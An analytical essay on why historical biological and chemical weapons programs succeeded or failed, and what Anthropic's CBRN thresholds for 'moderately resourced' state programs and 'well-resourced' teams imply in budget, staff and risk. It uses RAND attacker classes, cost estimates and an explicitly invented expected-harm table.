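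Spending is a poor guide partly because much of it went to other purposes. The leading scientific advocate of the Soviet program's expansion was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov seems to have seen weapons as the quickest way to pay for its recovery. He supposedly said that party leaders would refuse money for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. Still, several former Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov had little interest in weapons research and wanted the influence and funds that came with it.

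In South Africa, some of the diversion may have been criminal. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission asked for a judicial inquiry into whether directors of the project's companies took part in fraud, and into what happened to the street drugs those companies made. One chemist testified that he was bewildered by plans to use a quantity of Ecstasy worth a billion rand. That is ten times the reported cost of the entire program, so the figure presumably reflects street prices. An outside analyst who knew only the budget and the number of chemists could not have known that some of them were making Ecstasy.

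Other spending paid for idle production capacity. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight Soviet plants that existed mainly to begin production if a major war with the United States seemed close. These plants account for a good share of the program's size, but they would not have helped a scientist stuck on a research problem.

Staff numbers are similarly misleading because they leave out who was working and under what conditions. The Soviet program's founder, Yakov Fishman, was purged under Stalin in 1937. The secret police arrested many microbiologists and made some continue their research as prisoners, which Zilinskas describes as a way to obtain expertise cheaply. The main military institute also moved three times in about six years: to an island in 1937 after a fatal accident, to Saratov soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and to Kirov during the battle of Stalingrad. The number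 of employees might have been much the same after each move, but they had to set up their laboratories again.

### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation

In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which preceded the book of the same name, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that a program's success depends on how managers organize the work and the social setting in which scientists do it, as well as on information and expertise. She found the same obstacles in small programs as in large ones.

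Her book divides the causes into internal and external ones. The internal causes are the program's structure, its management style, and whether its staff can learn from each other. The external causes include the priority leaders give the program, the state of the economy, and foreign help, which is useful only if the recipients know enough to absorb it. She thinks the causes interact, so a good team may still fail under a paranoid government, and a supportive government can waste its money on a badly organized team.

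Her account centers on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and pass on in person, and that written instructions do not fully convey. She distinguishes two kinds. People can put the first kind into words, but only after they have worked side by side and noticed what needs explaining. The second is too complex or too unconscious to put into words, and newcomers acquire it only through long collaboration. Laboratory staff also constantly adapt published procedures to their own conditions and rarely write the changes down.

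An example from the American nuclear arsenal shows that this isn't limited to biology or to poor countries. In the early 2000s, the United States tried to make more of a foam material for the warheads of its Trident missiles. It had made the material before and had its own records, but many specialists had retired after the Cold War. The work had problems and its cost rose. A government that can lose the ability to repeat its own work would probably have even more trouble repeating someone else's from documents.

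Tacit knowledge also explains why continuity matters so much in her account. When the American and Soviet programs transferred work between sites or teams, they suffered long delays and repeated failures, even though the documents could move with the project. Aum Shinrikyo had the same problem on a smaller scale when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons. Iraq began with a reasonably strong group of professional scientists, but the regime deliberately broke continuity by soon replacing many of them with loyal members of the ruling party.

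Secrecy makes these problems worse. A covert program can't advertise for the best people, so it tends to choose people its leaders trust. It separates teams that would benefit from talking to one another, and it can't easily ask outsiders to check its results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy therefore raises a program's costs and lowers the quality of its science. If she is right, part of a large budget may go to concealment, and two programs that spend the same amount could have very different amounts left for research.

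For this reason, she considers the 1972 treaty more effective than its critics admit. It has no inspectors, but it forced later programs into secrecy. The Soviet Union created a special clearance for its expanded program, and Zilinskas reports that very few officials had it at first.

Management failures differed from country to country. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party, the KGB and the official trade unions all had representatives in the facilities, and some staff falsified results to satisfy their superiors. In South Africa, by contrast, scientists were completely free from political and military control, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the director, Wouter Basson, used this freedom for personal gain.

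Aum Shinrikyo allows an unusually direct comparison because it pursued two types of weapon with the same leaders and money. Its biological program failed, but its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult that drew on long interviews with its members, some of them on death row. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he stressed that biological work requires "a hands-on feel" and thought that chemical work depended less on it. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, although the cult's chemists may simply have been more skilled than its biologists.

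Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account fits only partly with Anthropic's claim about scarce experts. Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo lacked people with the right skills, so a world-leading specialist might have helped them a great deal. But the Soviet Union already employed many capable scientists, and they still struggled. She would say they lacked an organization in which they could work together for years, which one more specialist wouldn't have provided. These cases don't show how far an AI model could.

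### Did some programs simply lack time or priority?

Several of these programs may instead have failed because their governments didn't try very hard or didn't have enough time. This is quite plausible for the United States, whose leaders never gave biological weapons nearly the priority they gave nuclear ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly agrees, noting that the American biological program had no equivalent of Leslie Groves, the general who ran the wartime atomic bomb project and continually secured political support and money for it. Even the atomic bomb project had to compete for funds and materials.

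Calling this a failure of management leads to a different forecast than calling it a failure of priority, even though she counts priority among her outside causes. If low priority held the Americans back, a more determined government with similar scientists might have succeeded, but if the organization was at fault, greater determination might only have produced a larger and more expensive failure.

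Iraq may have lacked time. Six years is short compared with the decades the superpowers spent, and the Iraq Survey Group's description of the period as one of near-realization suggests that war interrupted the program before it reached its goal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the lack of expertise, the regime's violence, the secrecy and the lack of continuity, but these could have slowed the program without stopping it permanently. The evidence doesn't settle how much each cause mattered, because we can't know how the program would have developed without the Gulf War.

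Aum Shinrikyo had even less time before the police closed in. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers its conditions relatively favorable, since it had a stable base and enough resources to operate more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Bleek concludes that repeated failures didn't dissuade the cult. Two rich groups with the same budget and staff pose different problems if one is willing to fail for ten years and the other gives up after two.

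The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, objects that the main task of South Africa's Project Coast was to develop assassination weapons. He says it succeeded, since death squads linked to the government used these weapons extensively. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley may be right that the project couldn't have achieved anything more ambitious, but Hymans replies that its leaders would have organized it differently if that had been their goal. On this view, the project's small budget reflected its small ambitions, so the project is poor evidence that a small budget leads to failure.

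Hymans also thinks the book judges the Soviet program by too military a standard. An army wants weapons with precise and predictable effects that won't harm its own troops, but an attacker who only wants to kill civilians can ignore much of this. In 1979 a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk accidentally released a lethal agent. Hymans writes that tens of thousands of people might have died if the wind had been blowing toward the city. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident with an unfinished product and that an agent is not yet a weapon. That is a fair point about definitions, but a program can fall short of its goals and still be extremely dangerous.

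The Soviet program is the hardest case to explain by a lack of time or priority. It had 64 years, a huge workforce and, after 1971, strong support from the country's leaders. If it still disappointed its sponsors, there must have been another cause. Hymans wonders how such a badly managed program accomplished anything at all, and suggests that its size may have helped. Moscow couldn't control every scientist across so many scattered institutes, whereas scientists in Iraq's small program couldn't escape Saddam Hussein's control.

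Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this, because the authorities had representatives in every Soviet facility. She credits a few directors and politicians who protected good work, and says the program's fragmentation then kept their successes from spreading. Both views could be partly right. Scattered institutes might protect a good team from interference and also keep other teams from learning what it knew.

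Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, is more cautious. He thinks the Soviet program is a poor test of whether genetic engineering could lead to new weapons, because its troubles were so extensive that he wonders how it produced anything useful. A competent organization might have got much further with the same tools, and the tools have since improved. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects teams to need long practice even with new technology. Eden considers this an open question for methods such as modern gene editing, which appeared as the book was nearing completion.

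Five programs are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. The public learned about most of them through some kind of breakdown: defections from the Soviet Union, defeat in Iraq, the end of apartheid, and the arrests that followed the Tokyo attack. Only the United States closed its program openly and by choice. The comparison would miss a small, well-run program that stayed secret, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory predicts that such a program would do well for its size.

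## What budget, staff and facilities does "moderately resourced" imply?

Anthropic never specified a budget, headcount or facilities for the "moderately resourced state programs" of CBRN-4. A rough estimate is possible from Anthropic's other wording, the scales other organizations use for attackers, and ordinary research costs. On that estimate, the "well-resourced team" of 2026 has less than $10 million and perhaps 2 to 18 researchers. A moderately resourced state program would probably cost at least tens of millions of dollars, and it could also use buildings and protection that don't appear in its budget.

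### Clues in Anthropic's wording

"Millions of dollars" in the 2026 footnote most naturally means about $2 million to $9 million, since people usually say "tens of millions" for larger sums. The footnote's recent PhDs, like the entry-level biologists in the 2025 appendix, are early in their careers, but Anthropic doesn't specify how many there are or how long they have.

CBRN-3 limited novices to a year, but Anthropic did not cap their funding, so a novice with a rich patron could have as much money as a small state program. The state program also had experts and no time limit. The extra time matters because past state programs ran for anywhere from about six years to more than sixty.

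The safeguards that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry offer another clue. At the lower threshold, developers should show that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become much more dangerous. At the upper one, the safeguards should hold against "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", which suggests more than a handful of people. Anthropic adds that this would probably require security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels that the research institute RAND defined for protecting model weights. RAND matched each level to a class of attacker and described those attackers with figures.

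### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND published the classes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies. It calls them operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and applies them to the theft of research techniques.

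| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation | What they already have | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| **OC2** | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| **OC3** | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organizations, industrial spies |
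| **OC4** | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| **OC5** | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a criminal group but already have access to sensitive material. The figures are upper limits for each class, and RAND treats the classes as points on a continuum.

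Anthropic's "millions of dollars" falls between the limits of OC3 and OC4. A team with $5 million has too much money for OC3, but it would belong in OC4 only if it also had staff and state resources similar to those listed in that row. RAND also calls terrorist organizations in OC3 "well-resourced", although their budget for an operation is at most $1 million, so the term alone is a poor guide to how much money a group has.

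SL4 also doesn't show how large a team Anthropic had in mind for weapons, because Anthropic recommends roughly the same security level for its threshold on automated research. The actors there explicitly include users backed by "top-tier states".

### Why a hacker's budget doesn't fit a laboratory

The budgets in RAND's table leave out most of what the attackers have already paid for. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely cover their salaries. The hacking tools, servers and access to communication networks must come from earlier spending. RAND explains that for a state with such infrastructure, one more attack costs much less than developing the ability to attack. A way into a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state can maintain such capabilities and use them many times.

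Laboratories can reuse equipment, but each round of experiments uses up materials and staff time, and success in one project doesn't automatically carry over to the next. Laboratory work is also tied to one place. It needs a building, deliveries and a government that tolerates it or fails to notice it, whereas a hacker can attack a company on another continent from a rented server.

The comparison is even harder because the two kinds of work fail in different ways. An intruder can try many targets and may need only one weakness in each layer of a company's defenses, whereas a weapons team has to get a series of steps right. The failures of past programs suggest that money doesn't reliably fix a step that has gone wrong.

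RAND's scale also can't represent the team that Anthropic describes. RAND deliberately combines funding, expertise, staff numbers and infrastructure into one ranking, in which every class has all the abilities of the classes below it. That simplification is reasonable for a security department deciding how strong its defenses should be. But Anthropic's team is well funded and weak in one essential kind of expertise, and this imbalance is the whole reason a model might help it. Aum Shinrikyo was an extreme case, with the assets of a large company and a biological program that didn't work, so no single place on RAND's scale would describe it accurately.

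*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, keeps these elements separate. It gives four factors for judging how worrying a new capability is: how usable the technology is, how usable it is as a weapon, what it requires of the actors, and how well others could limit the harm. The third factor covers access to expertise, access to resources, and the "organizational footprint", roughly the size of the organization the work needs. RAND starts from the actor, whereas this framework starts from a capability and is used to assess what kind of actor could use it.

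The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), which the Department of Defense requested, assesses how AI-enabled biological tools could change the risk and help reduce it. Readers can use it with the 2018 framework to ask the same questions about actors when the new capability comes from AI.

The thresholds specify little about the three parts of the actor factor (team, budget and footprint). CBRN-4 referred to "moderately resourced" expert teams but gave no budget or footprint. The 2026 footnote gives an order of magnitude for resources and describes the team's education, but it also omits the footprint. Two groups with $5 million each would both fit, even if one had a single rented room and the other could use a national research institute.

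### What would ten recent PhDs cost?

To show what staff "millions of dollars" could support, this estimate assumes that ten recent PhDs work for three years in an ordinary American biology laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health set its stipend for new postdoctoral researchers at about $62,000 in 2025, so the low case assumes an annual salary of $65,000. The high case doubles this to approximate pay in the biotechnology industry. The other figures are round-number assumptions about general laboratory costs and don't describe any real program.

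| Item | Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Salaries** | Ten people for three years at $65,000 or $130,000 | $1.95 million | $3.90 million |
| **Benefits and payroll taxes** | 30% of salaries | $0.59 million | $1.17 million |
| **Materials and outside services** | $30,000 or $60,000 per person per year | $0.90 million | $1.80 million |
| **Equipment** | Bought once, at the start | $1.00 million | $3.00 million |
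| **Rent** | 3,000 square feet at $50 or $100 per square foot per year | $0.45 million | $0.90 million |
| **Total** | | **$4.9 million** | **$10.8 million** |

The total fits the footnote well. It comes to about $160,000 to $360,000 per researcher per year. At those rates, a budget of $2 million to $9 million would pay for 2 to 18 researchers over three years. Two researchers are hardly a team, so a program with "millions of dollars" probably has something like five to fifteen people, unless wages are much lower than in America.

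Delay would affect the total more than lower wages would. If the team paid a fifth of the low salary, the total would fall from $4.9 million to $2.9 million, because equipment, materials and rent would cost the same in this example. If the work took six years, about as long as Iraq's serious effort, the total would rise to between $8.8 million and $18.5 million. A team with "millions" could then run out of money before it learned whether its project would work.

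The same costing shows why Anthropic's threshold concerns the scarcity of experts rather than their salaries. If the team could hire a world-leading specialist for $1 million a year, she would add $3 million over three years, which a group with $8 million could afford if it economized elsewhere. Finding and recruiting her would therefore be a bigger obstacle than paying her.

### How the total compares with past programs

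The team is very small compared with past state programs. South Africa's Project Coast probably cost between $100 million and $150 million in today's dollars, or roughly $8 million to $12 million a year. The hypothetical team would spend about as much in three years as Project Coast spent in one. Project Coast had about 200 people, twenty times as many as the team.

The South African program seems to have spent no more per person than the hypothetical team. If all 200 people had worked for twelve years, the program would have cost about $40,000 to $60,000 per person per year in today's money. South African wages were probably lower than those in the example, and the staff may have been smaller for part of that time. Still, the state program differed from the hypothetical team mainly in its size and duration.

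Project Coast suggests that a "moderately resourced" biological or chemical program might have a lifetime budget of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, dozens to a few hundred staff, and one main laboratory with several supporting sites. This is only one case, and its government may have wanted little more than assassination weapons. A country with larger military ambitions might consider the same budget tiny, and a nuclear program would need a much larger one.

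Some private groups could also pay for the hypothetical team many times over. Even the high total of $10.8 million is about half a percent of Aum Shinrikyo's assets in today's money. A budget of a few million dollars is therefore not evidence that a state is involved.

### What a state gets without paying

The costing treats the team as a small company that rents its premises and pays for everything it uses. A government, however, can assign scientists already on its payroll to a weapons project and put them in an existing public health or agricultural institute. The official cost might then be $5 million when the real cost is several times higher. Comparing that $5 million with a private group's $5 million would be misleading, because the private group would have to spend much of its money on staff and facilities the state already has.

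Legal cover may be worth even more. RAND includes it among the state resources of OC4 and OC5, and it matters at least as much to a laboratory as to a hacking team. A private group working on weapons is breaking the law wherever its members live, and the police can end the project in a day, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo. A state program is protected by its own police, so its staff can work in the same place for many years, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers necessary for passing on tacit knowledge.

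A government also buys large amounts of scientific equipment and materials for hospitals, universities and farms, so its purchases for a weapons program can look ordinary. Its ministries are established customers, whereas a new private group has no purchasing history and gives sellers more reason to ask what it does. Foreign export controls can still obstruct a state, especially one under sanctions, so this advantage varies among governments.

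State backing also has drawbacks, such as the political interference that hampered several past programs. A private team of ten friends might avoid some of this, at least while it stayed small. State backing therefore has no fixed dollar value that could be added to the budget, but it would often be worth more than the few million dollars in the example.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar argument about stolen AI techniques. A method for training a better model is useful only to a group with enough computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although a weaker group could sell it to a stronger one. The benefit of a scientific idea to a weapons program also depends on what the program already has. A well-equipped state institute might test a model's good suggestion the next morning, while a group in a rented laboratory without the right equipment might be unable to use it.

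### Which present states could the phrase mean?

Anthropic named no countries. The best-known official list of suspected programs comes from the State Department's annual report on whether other countries comply with arms control agreements. In the April 2025 report, the section on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has entries for China, North Korea, Iran and Russia (State Department, 2025).

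The department is most definite about North Korea and Russia. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes its assessment that North Korea has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program, with capabilities dating to at least the 1960s. In recent years the department has also assessed that Russia maintains an offensive program.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the report describes Chinese military research in 2024 with possible weapons applications, and repeats a complaint that Beijing has not disclosed details of its past offensive work. The newspaper also lists Iran among the countries whose research raises doubts about their compliance with the treaty.

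The governments concerned deny violating the treaty, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence because it is classified. The United States is also judging its rivals. *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, the Arms Control Association's account of an earlier edition, notes that the department found the United States in compliance with all its obligations and raised concerns only about other countries. The findings may still be right, but they are the assessments of one government, and its intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion was badly mistaken.

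"Moderately resourced" describes a state's program, and a country's wealth is a weak guide to what it spends on one project. North Korea and Iran look like the most natural candidates, because both have trained scientists and are much poorer than the United States or China. But RAND cites an allegation that North Korea devotes 10% to 20% of its military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million, to cyber operations. If it can spend that much on a field it considers important, it could also run a biological program larger than Project Coast. A rich country might have only a small research effort that it keeps in reserve.

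The same government can also have different levels of resources for different weapons programs. North Korea has nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them, so its nuclear program is hard to call moderately resourced, whatever the state of its biological one. China and Russia could likewise have a moderately resourced program in one field despite their large defense budgets.

The official findings therefore don't reliably show which states CBRN-4 covered. North Korea's entry takes up only about a page, and the public evidence doesn't establish how much any of the four governments spends on biological weapons work or how many people do it. The phrase might also have included countries that the US government doesn't suspect, or doesn't name because they are its allies.

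### Are the state program and the well-resourced team the same actor?

The two phrases probably describe different actors, although some groups would fit both. The table compares the most plausible reading of each for biological and chemical weapons. Most of the figures are estimates, because the only one Anthropic gave was "millions of dollars" for the team.

| | Moderately resourced state program (2025) | Well-resourced team (2026) |
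|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars over its lifetime | About $2 million to $9 million |
| **Staff** | Dozens to a few hundred, including experts | About 5 to 15, with recent PhDs |
| **Facilities** | A main laboratory and supporting sites, some of which the state already owned | Perhaps one rented or borrowed laboratory |
| **Time** | Many years | Not given, but the money would last about three years |
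| **State protection** | Yes | Possible, but not necessary |

A "moderately resourced" state program is probably richer than a "well-resourced" group, likely because each adjective is relative to a different kind of actor. A few million dollars is a lot for a private group plotting an attack but very little for a government weapons program.

The 2026 team is much closer to the junior team in the 2025 appendix, but a small state program could still count as a well-resourced team. Anthropic gives the program with millions of dollars only as an example, and a state with young scientists but no leading specialist would need the same help from a model. The description fits less well once the state has recruited such a specialist.

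## Why do state programs sit at the higher tiers?

Four arguments support placing state programs at a higher tier than novices in a safety policy. It should take a more capable model to help skilled scientists than to help novices, and with that help the scientists might make a worse weapon than any novice could. There are also far fewer states than novices, and governments have strong reasons not to use biological weapons. These arguments explain fairly well why a model should reach the novice threshold first. They don't establish that states are the smaller danger, because that depends mostly on how likely a state is to use what it builds, which nobody can estimate well.

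Developers have published only part of this reasoning. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic justified CBRN-3 by the growing number of people who could do harm, but it gave no reason for CBRN-4. It came closest to a full explanation in its first Risk Report, from February 2026, where it wrote that novel weapons could do more damage than known ones, that it was less certain about every aspect of novel weapons, and that the people seeking them were "(for now) likely different and more sophisticated". It also argued that defenses would be hard to build and that a catastrophe might come with little warning, but it made both points about known weapons too, so they can't explain the order of the tiers.

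### Experts need a more capable model

A model can help a novice with textbook knowledge, but an expert team already has that knowledge. Anthropic compares the AI's role in developing a novel weapon to that of a team of world-class experts who help with hypotheses and design, which is far more demanding than teaching the basics.

Anthropic relied on this argument in its security rules for 2025. The ASL-3 protections had to keep model weights safe from criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not from state programs that target the company specifically. Anthropic reasoned that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. The exclusion therefore depends on the testing being accurate. If a model gave a state substantial help while still officially below CBRN-4, its weights would be least protected from state programs,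 which would gain the most from stealing them.

So far, Anthropic's models have approached the two thresholds in the expected order. In February 2026 the company judged that some of them "potentially" met the lower one, with high uncertainty, and that none met the upper one. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic later decided that this newer model had not reached the upper threshold either. This order is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Anthropic defines the upper threshold by a harder task. A model would probably pass the lower one first even if states had been getting more out of it than novices all along.

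### Worse weapons, and two kinds of AI tool

Anthropic and OpenAI both state that the upper tier concerns worse weapons. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink connects this worry to biological design tools, which developers train on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents. He argues that these tools mainly increase the worst harm a skilled actor could cause, while large language models, such as GPT-4, mainly give more people access to existing knowledge. In his scheme, language models correspond to the lower threshold and design tools to the upper one.

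Frontier safety policies, however, are mostly about general-purpose models. When Sandbrink wrote, universities and companies often released design tools openly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Most are probably of little use for weapons, but a state program might get much of its design help from software that no company's threshold covers.

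The distinction between chatbots and design tools has also become less sharp. Sandbrink expected that language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools, and that chatbots could make existing design tools easier to use. The 2026 review covers AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, and partly automated laboratories, as well as the older kinds of model. If a chatbot can operate a design tool, one product can both widen access and raise the ceiling.

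Sandbrink also mentions groups like Aum Shinrikyo as possible users of design tools, although he considers this unlikely because few people have the motive and the work would still take significant skill, time and resources. His argument therefore supports a higher tier for sophisticated actors in general, not just governments. He calls most of the risks he describes speculative.

### Few states and many novices

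Anthropic states the half of this argument about novices and leaves readers to infer the other half. It gives the novice half as the reason for CBRN-3, and used it in May 2025 to explain why ASL-3 security didn't have to stop employees recruited by a foreign state. It wrote that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, which they would more likely get through a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that defeats the filters on most questions) than through theft. The few employees able to steal a model would not change the risk much.

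Tens of millions of people have an undergraduate science degree, while the State Department's 2025 report has entries for four countries. Anthropic cites the State Department's findings as credible evidence that secret programs exist. Hardly any science graduates want to build a weapon, but a state weapons program has by definition already decided to try, so the difference in actual attempts is much smaller than the difference in potential actors.

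Sandbrink suggests that AI assistants could also lead more individuals and groups to attempt laboratory work by making it seem more achievable, which would increase the chance that one of them succeeds. This would happen even if the assistants were less helpful than people believed.

### What holds states back

Anthropic mentions only one restraint on states, which is that developing such weapons would violate international agreements. Retaliation and the danger to a country's own people probably restrain governments more than the treaties do. Anthropic doesn't discuss either, so it is an inference that they might be reasons to put states in a higher tier.

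The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and still expanded its program enormously. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the treaty helped mainly by forcing programs into secrecy, which made them less competent. If so, the treaty lowers the chance that a program succeeds more than the chance that a government starts one.

AI could weaken this effect. Sandbrink writes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programs. He expects AI systems that can do scientific work with little human input to let small groups achieve what used to take large ones. A government could then run a productive program in secret with far fewer people.

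Military doubts seem to have mattered more than law. According to Sandbrink, the United States always left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. He thinks Iraq never used its biological weapons because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation.

Iraq's behavior with chemical weapons fits this explanation. It used them against Iran in the 1980s, although it had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use in war. It did not use them in 1991 against the American-led coalition, which could have responded overwhelmingly.

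Contagious agents pose the greatest danger to a country's own people because they could spread back after their release. Governments therefore have the most reason not to use the weapons that could kill the most people. Sandbrink worries that AI design tools could change this by making biological weapons more predictable and easier to aim at a particular area or population, which might make them more attractive to governments. AI would then affect a state's willingness to attack as well as its ability.

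### A formula for added harm

A simple product brings these arguments together:

added expected harm = number of actors × chance of an attempt × rise in the chance of success × harm per success

The chance of an attempt means the chance that an actor tries to carry out an attack in a given year. The model's contribution is how much it raises the chance of success. The numbers in the table are invented and show only how the result depends on the inputs.

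| Invented case | Attempts per year | Rise in chance of success | Deaths per success | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | 1 | 1 percentage point | 10,000 | 100 |
| **Five state programs, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of use** | 0.005 | 20 points | 1 million | 1,000 |
| **Five state programs, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of use** | 0.00005 | 20 points | 1 million | 10 |
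| **Five state programs, 1-in-1,000 chance, modest help** | 0.005 | 2 points | 1 million | 100 |
| **One well-funded group with a 1-in-100 chance of use** | 0.01 | 20 points | 1 million | 2,000 |

The states and the novices add equal expected harm if the states' yearly chance of use is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,000, the states add ten times as much as the novices, and at 1 in 100,000, they add a tenth as much. So someone who agreed with every other number in the table could rank either group first, depending on a probability that is very small and hard to estimate.

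The averages also don't show how different the two risks would feel. In this example, the model causes one extra successful novice attack every hundred years, killing 10,000 people, and one extra successful state attack every thousand years, killing a million. A company could follow its policy for decades without learning whether either estimate was right.

Anthropic doesn't claim to have real values for these inputs. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says the company could not yet make confident quantitative statements about the expected damage even from individuals who use AI to obtain CBRN weapons. Its assessment of novel weapons is also qualitative. The company considers a well-resourced attempt, successful development, and release each plausible, but the whole sequence "highly unlikely". It still treats the threat as a priority because the damage could be so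 great.

The formula also assumes that a model affects only the chance of success. Suppose the five states already have a 50% chance of success and a 1-in-1,000 chance of use. Their expected toll is 2,500 deaths a year. If a model raises the chance of success to 70%, the toll rises by 1,000, as in the table, to 3,500. If the model also makes the weapon easier to control, and this doubles the chance of use, the toll reaches 7,000. If it makes the weapon three times as deadly as well, the toll reaches 21,000. AI may therefore make a state that is already good at making weapons more dangerous mainly by making the state more likely to use them or by making the weapons deadlier.

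### How likely is a state to use such a weapon?

History is compatible with a wide range of estimates for the yearly chance that a state biological program causes mass deaths in a deliberate attack. The American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programs lasted about 108 years in total, counting only Iraq's serious effort, and none is known to have caused mass deaths this way. If the yearly chance had been 1 in 100, the probability of seeing no such attack in that time would have been about 34%. It would have been 90% at 1 in 1,000 and 99.9% at 1 in 100,000.

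The choice of programs also matters. Japan's army attacked Chinese cities with biological weapons during the Second World War, which shows that a government can be willing to use such weapons when it expects no serious retaliation. The attacks are not evidence against deterrence, because China could not respond in kind.

Retaliation also requires the victim to know who attacked. An outbreak can look natural at first, and Sandbrink warns that language models could worsen the disinformation that makes attacks hard to attribute. A government might therefore hope to attack secretly, especially on a small scale, as South African death squads did with assassination weapons. A million deaths would prompt an investigation by every major intelligence agency, and a government could hardly count on staying hidden permanently. The possibility of secrecy is therefore a better reason to expect small attacks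 by states than very large ones.

Deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. Anthropic allows for them when it writes that a weapon might be deployed "deliberately or inadvertently". The Soviet accident at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. One such release in 108 years of state programs is a rate of about 1% a year, ten times the higher chance of use in the table. A program can have an accident without having a working weapon, so even the unsuccessful programs that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes could cause one. Most accidents would kill far fewer than a million people, but a contagious agent engineered to be worse than natural ones could be an exception. AI would add to this risk mainly by helping programs create such agents.

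If a state collapses, there is no longer a government for the threat of retaliation to deter. In the 1990s, the United States and its allies paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, partly out of fear that they would sell their skills abroad. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about tacit knowledge, scientists who scatter to different countries are much less useful than they were as a team. A good enough model might provide some of the help they used to get from their colleagues. This is speculative, but it would make a collapsed program more dangerous than past experience suggests.

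A government could also give a weapon to an armed group. It would lose control over the weapon and might still get the blame, so a government that fears retaliation has little reason to do this. But people inside a program may be less careful than the government. A. Q. Khan's network, for example, supplied Libya's nuclear program for money.

Deterrence is weakest against a funded group that wants mass deaths. Aum Shinrikyo had no territory to defend, and the certainty of a police response didn't stop it from attacking Tokyo. In the table, one such group with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an attack adds twice as much expected harm as five states at 1 in 1,000 each. Anthropic's current threshold suits this concern better than CBRN-4 did, because the team it describes doesn't need government backing. But in February 2026, the company still planned to focus on weapons programs and to consider smaller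 groups only once AI could plausibly help with novel weapons.

### Could states benefit first?

A state already has laboratories, staff and time, so it might benefit from modest help that a novice couldn't use. For example, a model that reads the literature faster or finds mistakes in data could help a working institute immediately. In the table, a gain of only two percentage points for the five states equals the whole effect on novices. On this view, a model might do serious harm through states before it did much through novices, and the "higher" threshold ought to come first. The order of the tiers instead assumes that it takes a more capable model to help a more capable actor.

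Anthropic designed the filters in its lower-tier safeguards mainly to deny sustained help to people without expertise, who it expected would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledged that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance, which it considered less likely. This approach is reasonable for novices, but an expert team stuck on one problem might need only a few good answers.

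Defenders of the usual order can reply that modest help adds little to what a state could do anyway. If its scientists would have solved the problem a month later by asking a colleague, the model has only saved them a month. Cyberattacks offer some support for this view. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes individual criminals, a politically motivated hacker and a state spy who each ran campaigns that until recently would have required many skilled people. In that field, AI seems to have helped weaker actors catch up. But cyberattacks can be carried out entirely on a computer, so this evidence may not extend to biology, where a novice with perfect instructions would still need a laboratory.

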